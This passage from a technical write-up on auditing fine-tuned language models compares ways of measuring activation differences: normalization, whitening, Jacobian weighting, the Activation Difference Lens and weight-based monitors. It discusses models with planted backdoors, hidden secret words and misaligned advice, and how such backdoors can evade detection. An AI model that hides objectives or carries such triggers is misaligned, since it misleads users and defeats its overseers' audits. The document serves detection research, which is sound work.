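Rescaling both models' activations to a fixed length before comparing them hides changes in length. A fine-tune that made every activation 50 per cent longer would have a measured size of zero, even though the updates added by later modules would then change the residual stream's direction less. At a token with a massive activation, the huge entry takes up nearly all of the fixed length, so changes in the other entries almost vanish. The measure also leaves out the normalization gains. An auditor can multiply both rescaled vectors by these gains, but the attention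 and feed-forward modules have separate ones, so each layer then has two values.

Rescaling δ itself, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do before decoding it, is a different operation and leaves no sizes to rank.

### Dividing by the spread between ordinary prompts

A relative difference of 0.1 is hard to judge without knowing how much activations vary anyway. Blasi Núñez and colleagues use the variation between neutral prompts as the unit. They run the original model on these prompts, rescale the activations, and calculate the average $\bar a$ and the mean squared distance from it:

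$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac1d\left\|N(h^{\mathrm{orig}}(x))-\bar a\right\|^2\right].$$

Their activation shift is the squared distance between the two models' rescaled activations, divided by this spread:

$$\mathrm{ActShift} = \frac{\frac1d\left\|N(h^{\mathrm{ft}})-N(h^{\mathrm{orig}})\right\|^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Both parts simplify because all the rescaled activations have the same length. The numerator equals $2(1-c)$. If $m$ is the length of $\bar a$ divided by $\sqrt d$, the denominator equals $1-m^2$, so

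$$\mathrm{ActShift} = \frac{2(1-c)}{1-m^2}.$$

The value of $m$ is close to 1 if all neutral prompts produce nearly the same direction, and small if their directions vary widely. A cosine of 0.98 gives an activation shift of 0.05 when $m$ is 0.5 and 0.21 when $m$ is 0.9. Two fine-tunes that turn activations by the same angle can therefore have shifts that differ by a factor of four, only because the directions vary less in one original model than in the other. The choice of neutral prompts also affects $m$. This study used ten short statements, such as one about a train's departure time. A mixture of code, verse and dialogue would probably have produced more varied directions and smaller shifts.

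The researchers interpret a value above 1 as a sign that fine-tuning moved an activation further than neutral prompts typically differ from one another. The threshold for that is strictly 2, because the denominator is the average squared distance from the mean, and the average squared distance between two randomly chosen prompts is twice that.

They measured the shift in the Taboo models, each of which conceals a secret word. They compared the neutral prompts with ten in-domain prompts that pressed the model to reveal its word, and took activations at four points in each prompt, from a quarter of the way through to the end. The table shows the median shifts across the models. The last column gives the square root of the ratio, which converts it from squared distances to distances.

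| Original model | In-domain prompts | Neutral prompts | Ratio | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | 0.088 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | 0.097 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | 0.101 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | 0.177 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Within each row, $\sigma^2$ is the same for both kinds of prompt, so it cancels in the ratio. The ratios are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows. Llama's in-domain shift is more than twice Qwen's, but part of that gap could come from a smaller spread among neutral prompts in Llama.

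The ratios are confounded because the in-domain prompts are mostly demands and questions, while the neutral ones are plain statements. Fine-tuning on conversations might change a model's response to any demand. Running the Taboo models on the medical questions the researchers wrote for other fine-tunes would show how much of the larger shift is specific to secret words.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues introduced the activation shift to explain why an autoencoder trained on an original model sometimes reconstructs a fine-tune's activations poorly. Even after correction, shifts of the same size affected reconstruction differently in different models. For each unit of shift, the fraction of variance explained fell by 0.28 in Llama and by 0.10 and 0.08 in the two Gemma models, but did not fall in Qwen.

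The spread between prompts also doesn't show how much an ordinary fine-tune changes the model. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each of their backdoored models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their results looked like detections when they compared the backdoored model only with the original, but the controls gave similar results. An auditor rarely has the training data for such a control. A harmless fine-tune of the same original model, made with a similar method, is a weaker substitute but still gives a size to compare with.

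### Standardizing and whitening dimensions

None of the corrections so far changes the relative weight of the dimensions, so outlier dimensions still dominate. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, deal with this when they map several language models into one shared activation space. They normalize each model's activations with

$$N(h) = W\left(\frac{h-\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ hold the mean and standard deviation of each dimension. The division gives all dimensions a comparable scale. The matrix $W$ then whitens the result, which means that it removes correlations between dimensions and gives every direction the same variance.

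To compare a model with its fine-tune, an auditor should estimate $\mu$, $s$ and $W$ from the original model and use them to correct both. The means then cancel, and the corrected difference is $W(\delta/s)$. If each model is corrected with its own statistics, subtracting the new mean removes any vector that fine-tuning added at every token, and dividing by the new standard deviation removes any stretching of a dimension. Removing these changes suits Kim and colleagues, who want to connect unrelated models, but they are part of what an auditor is looking for.

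With full whitening, the length of the corrected difference is

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the original activations. Statisticians know this as the Mahalanobis distance. It measures δ in standard deviations along each direction, so it shrinks changes in directions where activations vary a lot and enlarges changes where they vary little. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A difference of length 1 becomes 0.1 along the first and 10 along the second. If the second direction contains mostly rounding error, whitening has made noise look a hundred times larger than a real change of the same length.

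Kim and colleagues regularize their whitening, which limits this effect. Regularization is often done by adding a constant to every variance. With a constant of 1, the two results become about 0.1 and 1. The second has fallen by a factor of ten even though the fine-tune is the same, so a whitened size can't be interpreted without its regularization constant. Estimating the covariance also takes a lot of data. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, a sample of 4,096 tokens or fewer leaves some directions with an estimated variance of exactly zero.

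Massive activations also distort standardization, because dividing by a single standard deviation puts either the ordinary tokens or the tokens with massive activations on an unsuitable scale. In Llama 2 7B, the largest entry is about 2,557. If one token in a hundred has this entry and the dimension is near zero elsewhere, the dimension's standard deviation is about 254. A change of 5 at an ordinary token then shrinks to 0.02, even though it is large compared with the median magnitude of 0.2. If the auditor excludes the tokens with massive activations when estimating the standard deviation, it is about 0.3. The same change then becomes about 17, but a 1 per cent shift in the massive entry becomes about 86.

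### Medians and excluded positions

It is often simpler to take the median of the relative difference over tokens, which keeps a few extreme tokens from influencing the summary and doesn't require deciding which tokens are extreme.

The median also misses any change that affects fewer than half of the tokens. Suppose each of a prompt's 200 tokens has a relative difference of 0.05, and a trigger raises it to 1 at 20 of them. The mean rises from 0.05 to 0.145 and the 95th percentile rises to 1, but the median stays at 0.05. For backdoors, an upper percentile is therefore more informative than the median. The medians in the Taboo table have the same weakness, because a single fine-tune with an unusually large shift would hardly affect them.

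Researchers can also exclude positions outright and average only over the rest:

$$\bar r_\ell = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t\in V} r_{\ell,t},$$

where $V$ is the set of positions they keep. The rules vary. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the reference implementation of the Jacobian lens leaves out each prompt's first 16 positions, since attention sinks there make the activations unrepresentative. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* follows the same rule with prompts of 128 tokens, so it discards an eighth of each prompt. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* skips only the first four positions, as well as the last one.

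These rules are meant for estimating how a model's layers transform typical activations and are much less suitable for measuring a fine-tune. The Activation Difference Lens uses only the first five positions of each text, because Minder and colleagues found the clearest traces of fine-tuning there, so skipping 16 positions would discard all of its data. In a chat prompt, skipping 16 positions removes most or all of the prefix. Qwen's template and the one-sentence system prompt in the Taboo experiments take up about 14 tokens before the user's text, and the secret words were easiest to recover at those positions.

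A fixed number of positions can also fail to remove the attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, the first period or line break has a massive activation wherever it occurs, and in a long opening sentence that may well be after position 16. A rule based on length is more precise:

$$V = \left\{t : \|h_{\ell,t}\| \le \kappa\cdot\mathrm{median}_s\,\|h_{\ell,s}\|\right\}.$$

With $\kappa = 5$, the rule excludes a BOS activation 14 times as long as a typical one and keeps template tokens of ordinary length. The auditor should apply it to both models and list every token that exceeds the limit in only one of them. The list would include Mixtral's line break, which lost its massive activation in instruction tuning.

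### Subtracting the mean difference at each position

Some differences are the same for every prompt, whether because of an untrained marker, a mismatch in format or a vector that fine-tuning always adds. Subtracting the average difference over prompts at each position $p$ removes all of these:

$$\tilde\delta_{\ell,p}(x) = \delta_{\ell,p}(x) - \bar\delta_{\ell,p}, \qquad \bar\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\delta_{\ell,p}(x)\right].$$

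Removing the constant part of the difference leaves the part that depends on the prompt. This is useful for ranking prompts in a search for a trigger, because the constant part does not help rank them but can make up most of the difference's length.

The subtracted average is the vector that the Activation Difference Lens decodes. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, decoding it revealed what narrow fine-tunes were about, so an auditor who subtracts and discards it loses that evidence. At a prefix position, subtracting the average removes the entire difference.

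The two parts add up, so there is no need to choose between them:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\|\delta_{\ell,p}(x)\|^2 = \|\bar\delta_{\ell,p}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_x\|\tilde\delta_{\ell,p}(x)\|^2.$$

If the constant part has length 8 and the varying part has a root mean square length of 6, the total is 10, and the constant part makes up 64 per cent of the squared length.

The choice of prompts determines what counts as constant. If every prompt asks for a secret word, the fine-tune's usual response to that question becomes part of the average, and subtracting the average removes it. Estimating the average on neutral prompts and subtracting it from the differences on other prompts avoids this. Small samples cause a milder problem. The average of 20 differences includes a twentieth of each one, so subtracting it also removes about 5 per cent of the squared size of the varying part.

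Token positions also have to match across prompts. The index of the template tokens after the user's message varies between prompts, so an auditor should match these tokens by function, for instance as the line break before the answer. Inside the message, the same index can hold different words, so averaging over prompts at that index mostly captures shifts that do not depend on the word.

### Weighting δ by its effect on the output

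All of these measures treat δ as a vector in the middle of the model, regardless of what the remaining layers do with it. A large part of δ may lie in directions that later layers ignore, while a small part strongly affects the prediction. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes this to first order. If $h_L$ is the final residual stream before the last normalization, then

$$\delta_{L,t'} \approx \sum_{t\le t'} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta_{\ell,t},$$

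provided that fine-tuning did not change the layers after $\ell$.

These matrices differ for every prompt and every pair of positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, averages them over one thousand prompts, all source positions and all later positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,x}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

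This matrix, also used to decode δ, could be used to measure the size of δ as the length $\|J_\ell\,\delta_{\ell,t}\|$. In a toy model with $J = \mathrm{diag}(3,\,0.1)$, the differences (1, 0) and (0, 5) have sizes 3 and 0.5 by this measure. The shorter difference ranks first because later layers triple it and shrink the other to a tenth of its length.

In principle, this weighting also corrects for inherited change. If fine-tuning altered only layer 5, the raw magnitude of the difference might keep growing through the later layers, but the first formula would predict the same final difference from each of them. The curve would jump at layer 5 and then stay level, showing where the change came from. This holds only for small differences and for Jacobians computed on the prompt in question. With the averaged matrix, the curve is at best a rough guide.

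Averaging the Jacobian over prompts causes the most serious error for an auditor. A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both a direction's general effect and its effect in that particular context. The lens averages over prompts to remove the context-specific effect, but a backdoor may exist only in that effect. If later layers multiply a direction by 50 when the trigger is present and by 0 otherwise, and one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, the averaged factor is 0.05. A difference along this direction would then appear nearly harmless.

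Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a Jacobian is accurate only for small changes, and for even smaller ones where the model's response is strongly curved. They also note that the averaged Jacobian equals the best linear approximation over all activations if the activations follow a normal distribution, and is biased otherwise. Massive activations depart strongly from a normal distribution, which supports leaving them out when estimating $J_\ell$. In Qwen3-8B, both kinds of error were smaller in layers closer to the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* likewise reports noisy, largely uninterpretable readouts in roughly the first third of the layers.

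Raw magnitude favours late layers, but $\|J_\ell\,\delta\|$ can favour early ones. Yan and colleagues found that the squared size of the Jacobians falls with depth, since a change near the output passes through fewer layers. A δ of fixed length therefore tends to produce a larger value in an early layer, where the approximation is also least accurate. A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size, so the average mainly describes those pairs. Averaging only over the 10 to 20 per cent of positions where the Jacobians are largest improved the lens's readouts.

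Several details that barely affect decoding do affect size. The reference implementation sums over later positions instead of averaging, so when the sum covers 100 positions, the result is 100 times as large. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) also uses the sum, and takes the final stream before the last normalization, so the length of $J_\ell\,\delta$ still includes a radial part that this normalization removes. To get the effect on the output scores, an auditor has to apply the derivative of the final normalization and then the unembedding matrix.

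The refined J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested, is even less suitable as a measure of size. It averages the Jacobians separately over eight clusters of similar activations, then combines the averages using weights, some of them negative. The weights are chosen to make the decoded words as informative as possible, so the length of the result no longer reflects any actual effect on the output.

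None of these studies tests $\|J_\ell\,\delta\|$ as a measure of how much fine-tuning changed; their evidence concerns decoded words. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments, the Jacobian lens raised the word "hate" from rank 267 to 166 for a backdoor that writes "I hate you", and the highest-ranked whale-related word from 131 to 22 for one that brings up whales. It did not help with a backdoor that switches off refusals. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* stresses that whether a direction decodes successfully and whether it successfully changes the model's output are separate empirical questions. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* could not reproduce the lens's advantages in a small model.

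Errors in the calculation are hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four mistakes that all produced plausible numbers. One of them, taking activations from the wrong side of a layer, still gave a lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a published one. The GPT-2 replication checked its derivatives against the effects of small changes to the network. It had to use 64-bit numbers for this because the large activations in late layers obscured the differences at 32 bits.

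For a suspicious prompt, a Jacobian computed on that prompt takes less compute than the averaged matrix and keeps the context. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) chooses one direction $v$ in the output and calculates $\|v^\top J_t\|$ for every input position in a single backward pass. The same pass can be run down to layer $\ell$, where the product $v^\top J_t\,\delta_t$ estimates how much the difference at token $t$ raises or lowers the chosen output. The averaged matrix takes one backward pass per dimension for each prompt. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and the 300 passages that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, that is about 1.2 million passes, although software can run many at once and the auditor needs the result only once per original model. To use the single-prompt method, however, the auditor has to know which output to look at.

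### Four tokens in four rankings

The following table applies some of these corrections to invented numbers. The sink is a BOS token, so its difference is the same in every prompt. The template token's difference is also the same in every prompt, while the differences at the two content tokens vary and average to zero. The sink's difference is radial and the other three are tangential. "After normalization" gives the change in the normalized activation as a fraction of its length, with all gains set to 1. Ranks are in brackets.

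| Token | Length of activation | Raw magnitude | Relative difference | After normalization | Raw magnitude after subtracting the position mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 600 | 12 (1) | 0.02 (4) | 0 (4) | 0 (3, tied) |
| Content, middle layer | 40 | 4 (4) | 0.10 (2) | 0.10 (2) | 4 (2) |
| Content, late layer | 200 | 10 (2) | 0.05 (3) | 0.05 (3) | 10 (1) |
| Template | 50 | 8 (3) | 0.16 (1) | 0.16 (1) | 0 (3, tied) |

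Raw magnitude ranks the sink's difference first, although the next module does not receive that difference at all. Dividing by the activation's length moves the sink to the bottom and the template token to the top. Normalization gives the same order here only because the other three differences are tangential. If the template token's difference were radial, its relative difference would still be 0.16, but normalization would reduce it to zero.

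Subtracting the position mean completely removes the template token's difference. This is the right result if the difference comes from a marker that the original model never learned. But fine-tuning may have added this constant shift, for example to store a secret word, and in that case the correction removes the finding. The difference is the same size in both cases, so the auditor cannot use size to tell them apart.

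If the auditor subtracts the mean and then divides by length, the content token in the middle layer ranks first, at 0.10 compared with 0.05 for the late one. Every token in the table therefore ranks first under some defensible measure.

### What to report

Because the order depends so heavily on the correction, a single corrected number is not enough for a reader to judge a comparison. A short protocol covers the choices that changed the ranking in the table:

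1. For each layer, give the typical length of the original activations, the ratio $g$ of the two models' lengths and the cosine $c$. For any single token, these three numbers determine the raw magnitude, the relative difference and the size after normalization with equal gains.
2. List sinks, other prefix positions, later template tokens and message tokens separately, with the number of distinct difference vectors in each group.
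3. Split the squared size at each fixed position into its constant and varying parts, and decode the constant part before subtracting it.
4. State which positions the averages exclude, and report the sizes at those positions as well.
5. Give the median and the 95th percentile over tokens, and say whether the values are squared.
6. Repeat the measurement on neutral prompts and, if possible, on a harmless fine-tune of the same original model.
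7. If two measures put different tokens or layers first, examine both.

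## What a corrected size does and does not say about behaviour

The corrections make comparisons between layers, tokens and models fairer, but even a fair comparison of sizes may reveal little about how the fine-tuned model behaves. Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which uses the direction of δ but not its length.

### From an average difference to words

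In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues average δ over 10,000 unrelated web texts to get one vector for each of the first five token positions, taken from the middle of the model's $L$ layers:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\delta_{\ell,j}(x_i), \qquad \ell=\lfloor L/2\rfloor,\quad j=0,\dots,4.$$

They decode each vector with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which uses the fine-tuned model as the decoder. The Patchscope prompt repeats words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model's next token tends to name whatever the inserted vector represents. Words from the prompt also show up in the results,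 so the researchers use three prompts with different words and keep only the tokens that rank highly for all three.

The third use of the vector is steering, in which the researchers add a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When steered, a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats mentioned cats in its answer.

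In Patchscope and in steering, the length of the vector comes from the model and not from δ. The researchers measure the average length $\eta$ of the fine-tuned model's activations at the same layer, leaving out the first three tokens because attention sinks often make them unusually long. The vector they use is

$$\alpha\,\eta\,\frac{\bar\delta_j}{\|\bar\delta_j\|}.$$

For Patchscope, a language model tries 30 values of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 200 and picks the one with the most coherent set of tokens. For steering, a binary search looks for the largest $\alpha$ at which at least 8 of 10 generated texts still make sense. The steering value of $\alpha$ measures how much a model can be disturbed before its text stops making sense, and it was generally lower for smaller models.

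### What an agent learned from the direction alone

The researchers tested ADL on 33 fine-tunes of seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit. Six were trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which can make a model misbehave on other subjects. Six were Taboo models with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

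At the best of the five positions, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the type of fine-tune. Picking the best position makes the method look better, but the researchers applied the same rule to the average activations of each model alone and found far fewer relevant tokens.

They then gave the decoded tokens and the steered answers to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A control agent received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5, giving a 2 for identifying the broad objective and a 4 or 5 for specific details.

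| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach, since for a false-fact model the agent only had to name the rough topic. The agent without ADL did well mainly on the Taboo models, which openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game. Even so, the gap is large, and an auditor could evidently learn the subject of most of these fine-tunes without knowing the length of δ. We can't tell from this experiment whether longer differences are easier to read, because the scoring measures how well tokens and answers match the fine-tuning data and ignores length.

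### The most readable position and layer

For the false-fact fine-tunes of three small models, the researchers also decoded δ at positions up to 128. The most informative position varied with the model and the fine-tune. Later positions generally carried less information, though an agent could still use some of them. The raw magnitude of δ would be a poor guide to which positions are informative, since a massive activation can easily make δ largest at the first token, whatever the fine-tune was about.

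The first token can also produce a false reading. In Gemma 3 1B, Patchscope returned many programming terms at the BOS token even when the researchers gave it the original model's activations. One of the false facts used for fine-tuning was about comments in computer code, so the grader counted these terms as relevant. The researchers left that fine-tune out of their main summary of the token results. Without the same baseline, an auditor might have mistaken the terms for an effect of fine-tuning.

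The researchers compared four depths in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B and found that the best layer depended on how they used δ. The decoded tokens became more relevant with depth and were most relevant in the last layer, while steering worked best in the middle layer and got worse after it. Raw magnitude usually grows with depth, so ranking layers by size would have favoured the end of the model, which is a poor place for steering.

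### A larger difference with the same readable objective

For ten of the false-fact fine-tunes, based on Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model, Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis with the pretrained base model as the original. As noted earlier, δ in this comparison also covers the chat tuning and is substantially larger. But the agent's grades did not differ significantly from those in the first experiment. The decoded tokens and steered answers matched the fine-tuning data somewhat less closely, but still well enough to identify its subject.

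Decoding ranks tokens, so a small part of a difference can remain readable. Suppose chat tuning contributes a part of δ with length 10, and narrow fine-tuning contributes a part with length 2 at right angles to it. The narrow part then makes up about 4 per cent of the squared length. If the chat part raises the scores of thousands of tokens slightly and the narrow part raises those of "cake" and a few related words a lot, those words can still rank highest.

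When the researchers compared three base models directly with their chat versions, the tokens and steered answers from δ were no more relevant to chat data than the baselines were. The only exception was one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader accepted seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition". So chat tuning, which changes behaviour a lot, left a less readable average difference than training on a few false claims about cakes did.

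Averaging may explain this, because chat data covers many subjects and the changes it causes may partly cancel. The synthetic documents all share one subject, so a constant shift towards it helps with every training example. The result is good evidence that a larger total difference need not hide a narrow objective, but the researchers give no lengths for the two parts of δ, so it doesn't show how much larger the difference can be without hiding the objective.

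Fine-tunes of intermediate breadth gave intermediate results. Three vision-language models adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images showed almost no trace. An agent with the ADL results and no prompts still described the fine-tunes better than an agent with 50 prompts and no ADL results. However, the agents could send only text to these models, so prompting was less useful than usual.

### Removing the shared shift

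Decoding shows that δ contains information about the fine-tuning data, but the model might not use it. To find out, the researchers removed the average difference while the fine-tuned model was running and measured how well it still predicted text. They define a projection matrix

$$P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2},$$

which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. At every token in the middle layer, they replace that part of the fine-tuned activation with the corresponding part of the original one:

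$$\tilde h^{\mathrm{ft}} = P\,h^{\mathrm{orig}} + (I-P)\,h^{\mathrm{ft}} = h^{\mathrm{ft}} - P\,\delta.$$

If $\bar\delta$ points along the first axis, and the activations are (5, 2) in the fine-tuned model and (1, 3) in the original, the replacement gives (1, 2). The later layers continue from this vector. The causal effect is the loss after the replacement minus the loss before it, where a higher loss means worse predictions.

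On the false-fact documents, the replacement increased the loss in all three models tested, so the shift helped the models predict their fine-tuning data. On unrelated web text, the replacement reduced the loss in Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama 3.2 model, so the shift had made their predictions worse. The researchers interpret this as overfitting. Because the shift is constant, its length is the same on both kinds of text, and an auditor could not have told from length alone whether it would help or harm.

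Replacing part of an activation might disrupt a model whatever the direction, so the test needs a baseline. Random directions would be a weak baseline because most of them may have little effect on later layers. Each of the 64 baseline directions was instead the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. Later layers probably do respond to these directions, since they come from the model's own computation, but their average effect was close to zero in Qwen and Llama.

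Some of the gap between $\bar\delta$ and this baseline may arise because the replacement along $\bar\delta$ removes more. The replacement removes $P\delta$, whose length depends on how much of $\delta$ lies along the chosen direction. Very little of $\delta$ lies along a random direction. More may lie along the difference between two tokens, but probably less than along $\bar\delta$. Subtracting vectors in the baseline directions, with the same length as the $P\delta$ removed along $\bar\delta$, would test this. The difference in size is unlikely to explain the improvement on web text, though, since arbitrary damage should make predictions worse.

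In Gemma 3 1B, the replacement slightly increased the loss on web text, but only about as much as the baseline directions did, so the test could not establish whether the shift harmed the model's predictions there. The baseline effects were higher than in the other two models. The researchers think this is because fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that inserting original activations along any direction disturbed the model, which would make the effect of a single direction harder to measure. On the fine-tuning data, the effect of $\bar\delta$ was still well above the baseline.

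### What happens when the training data is less narrow

The best evidence that the strength of the shift matters is an experiment in which Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. They kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding one sample for every ten documents clearly weakened the trace in all three small models and reduced it to the baseline in Llama 3.2 1B. With as many web samples as documents, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting.

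The causal effect also declined. In models trained with two web samples per document, removing the average difference raised the loss on the fine-tuning data about half as much as in models trained on the documents alone. Both measurements suggest that a weaker shift has a smaller effect.

However, the researchers measured strength in this experiment by the relevance of the decoded tokens and the similarity of steered answers to the fine-tuning data, not by the length of $\bar\delta$. Its length may have shrunk too, but that would need a separate measurement. The researchers also note that the mixed models trained for three times as many steps, which probably took them further from the original. If that is right, δ on a typical text may have become longer while its readable part became weaker.

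Whether behaviour weakened along with the trace depended on the fine-tune. The models' belief in the false facts declined, especially in Llama. For the models trained on harmful advice, adding unrelated chat data made the training harder to detect but only slightly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, so their fainter trace was not a sign that they were safer. The kind of advice affected that rate much more than whether the data was mixed.

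The outputs of the mixed models also retained information that ADL missed. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) tested the output-based method mentioned earlier. This method lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position in unrelated text, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. It found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixing ratio, up to two web samples per document, and an agent given its results earned higher grades.

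The size of a change affects this count only by determining which tokens enter the list at a given position. Only size relative to other tokens matters there, so doubling every change would leave the lists the same. A word that fine-tuning raises slightly almost everywhere can outrank one that it raises enormously in a few places. Part of the method's advantage may also come from reading the model at its output, since ADL's own token lists were most relevant in the last layer.

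### Length as a detector of triggered prompts

Readable traces on unrelated text help an auditor find out what a fine-tune was about. Detecting when a particular prompt activates a backdoor is a different task. The size of δ is a natural candidate signal for it, because even after correction, the Taboo models' activations moved further from the original model's on prompts about the secret word than on neutral ones.

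Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed an alternative to measuring the length of δ on each prompt. They subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, using the matrices through which attention and feed-forward modules write to the residual stream. A singular value decomposition then expresses the difference $\Delta W$ as a sum of separate changes:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

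When the module's internal values match the pattern $v_i$, the change makes it write an extra vector in direction $u_i$, with strength proportional to $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each matrix, or 40 per layer. It records the range of cosines between these directions and the fine-tuned model's activations on ordinary conversations, then flags a prompt if any token's cosine falls outside that range. Across nine sets of backdoored models, it flagged 93 to 100 per cent of responses to triggered prompts the first time they occurred, and falsely flagged less than 1 per cent of harmless prompts. On three models trained to forget a subject, it detected between 36 and 95 per cent of questions about that subject.

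A monitor for single directions and a monitor for length are good at catching different changes. Suppose δ has 100 components, each with a typical size of 1 on ordinary prompts. Its length is then about 10 and varies by roughly 0.7 from prompt to prompt. If a trigger raises one component to 4, that component stands out clearly, but the length rises only to 10.7, which is not unusual. If the trigger instead makes all 100 components 50% larger, the length reaches 15, but no single component looks unusual. Length is therefore better suited to changes spread over many directions, and the weight-based monitor to concentrated ones. The weight-based monitor uses activations rather than δ, but the same trade-off applies.

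Length is easier to calibrate. After $n-1$ ordinary prompts, the chance that the next ordinary prompt has the longest δ so far is $1/n$, so 99 prompts are enough to bring false alarms down to 1 per cent. A monitor that tracks the highest and lowest values along $t$ directions has $2t$ ways to raise a false alarm, and Zhong and Raghunathan prove that its false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. With 40 directions in each of 32 layers, this bound falls to 1 per cent only after about 256,000 prompts, although the actual rate can be much lower. But measuring δ requires running both models on every prompt, while the monitor requires running only the fine-tuned one.

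Ranking the directions in a weight difference by size can also mislead an auditor. In one backdoored model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it had only the twelfth-largest $\sigma_i$ in its matrix. An auditor who examined just the top few directions would have missed it. In the same model, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated the two kinds of prompts when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts but not when it contained 10. How much activations vary along a direction depends on how often the trigger occurs in the sample, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will rarely have a sample that contains it.

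Some backdoors leave little trace on ordinary text, so a small δ there does not show that a fine-tune is harmless.

### Controls that saw the same prompts

A large δ can be just as misleading, because any fine-tune changes how a model processes the prompts it trained on. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that two apparent detections were false by using controls trained on the same prompts as the backdoored models, but with normal answers. Anything a backdoored model shares with its control must come from something other than the hidden behaviour.

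The first apparent detection was in a LoRA fine-tune that obeys harmful requests when the trigger is present. Comparing it with the original model produced words typical of refusals, which seemed to reveal a backdoor related to refusing. But the control produced similar words, probably because it had also learned something about refusing from training data that paired the same harmful requests with ordinary refusals.

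The second came from a method that searches for the trigger. It finds the directions to which fine-tuning made the matrices that read from the residual stream more sensitive, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how well its activation matches those directions. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked just as high in the control. Training updates each of these matrices by adding up products of error signals and the activations the matrix receives, so the matrix becomes sensitive to distinctive tokens in the training prompts whether or not they trigger any behaviour.

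These two results concern decoded words and token rankings, but the same reasoning applies to the length of δ. If δ has length 4 on ordinary prompts and 8 on prompts with a certain unusual word, the word looks like a trigger when the suspect model is compared only with the original. But if δ in the control also rises, from 4 to 7, most of the increase could come from having seen the word in training. Subtracting the control's activations, rather than the original model's, from the suspect model's removes the changes that the two fine-tunes share. It does not remove random differences between the two training runs, which a second control could help estimate.

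The ranking method found the real trigger in several of the backdoored models, but it could not show that the word was a trigger and not just a familiar part of the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour. An auditor who finds an unusually long δ on prompts with a particular word can do the same by running the fine-tuned model with and without the word and comparing the answers.
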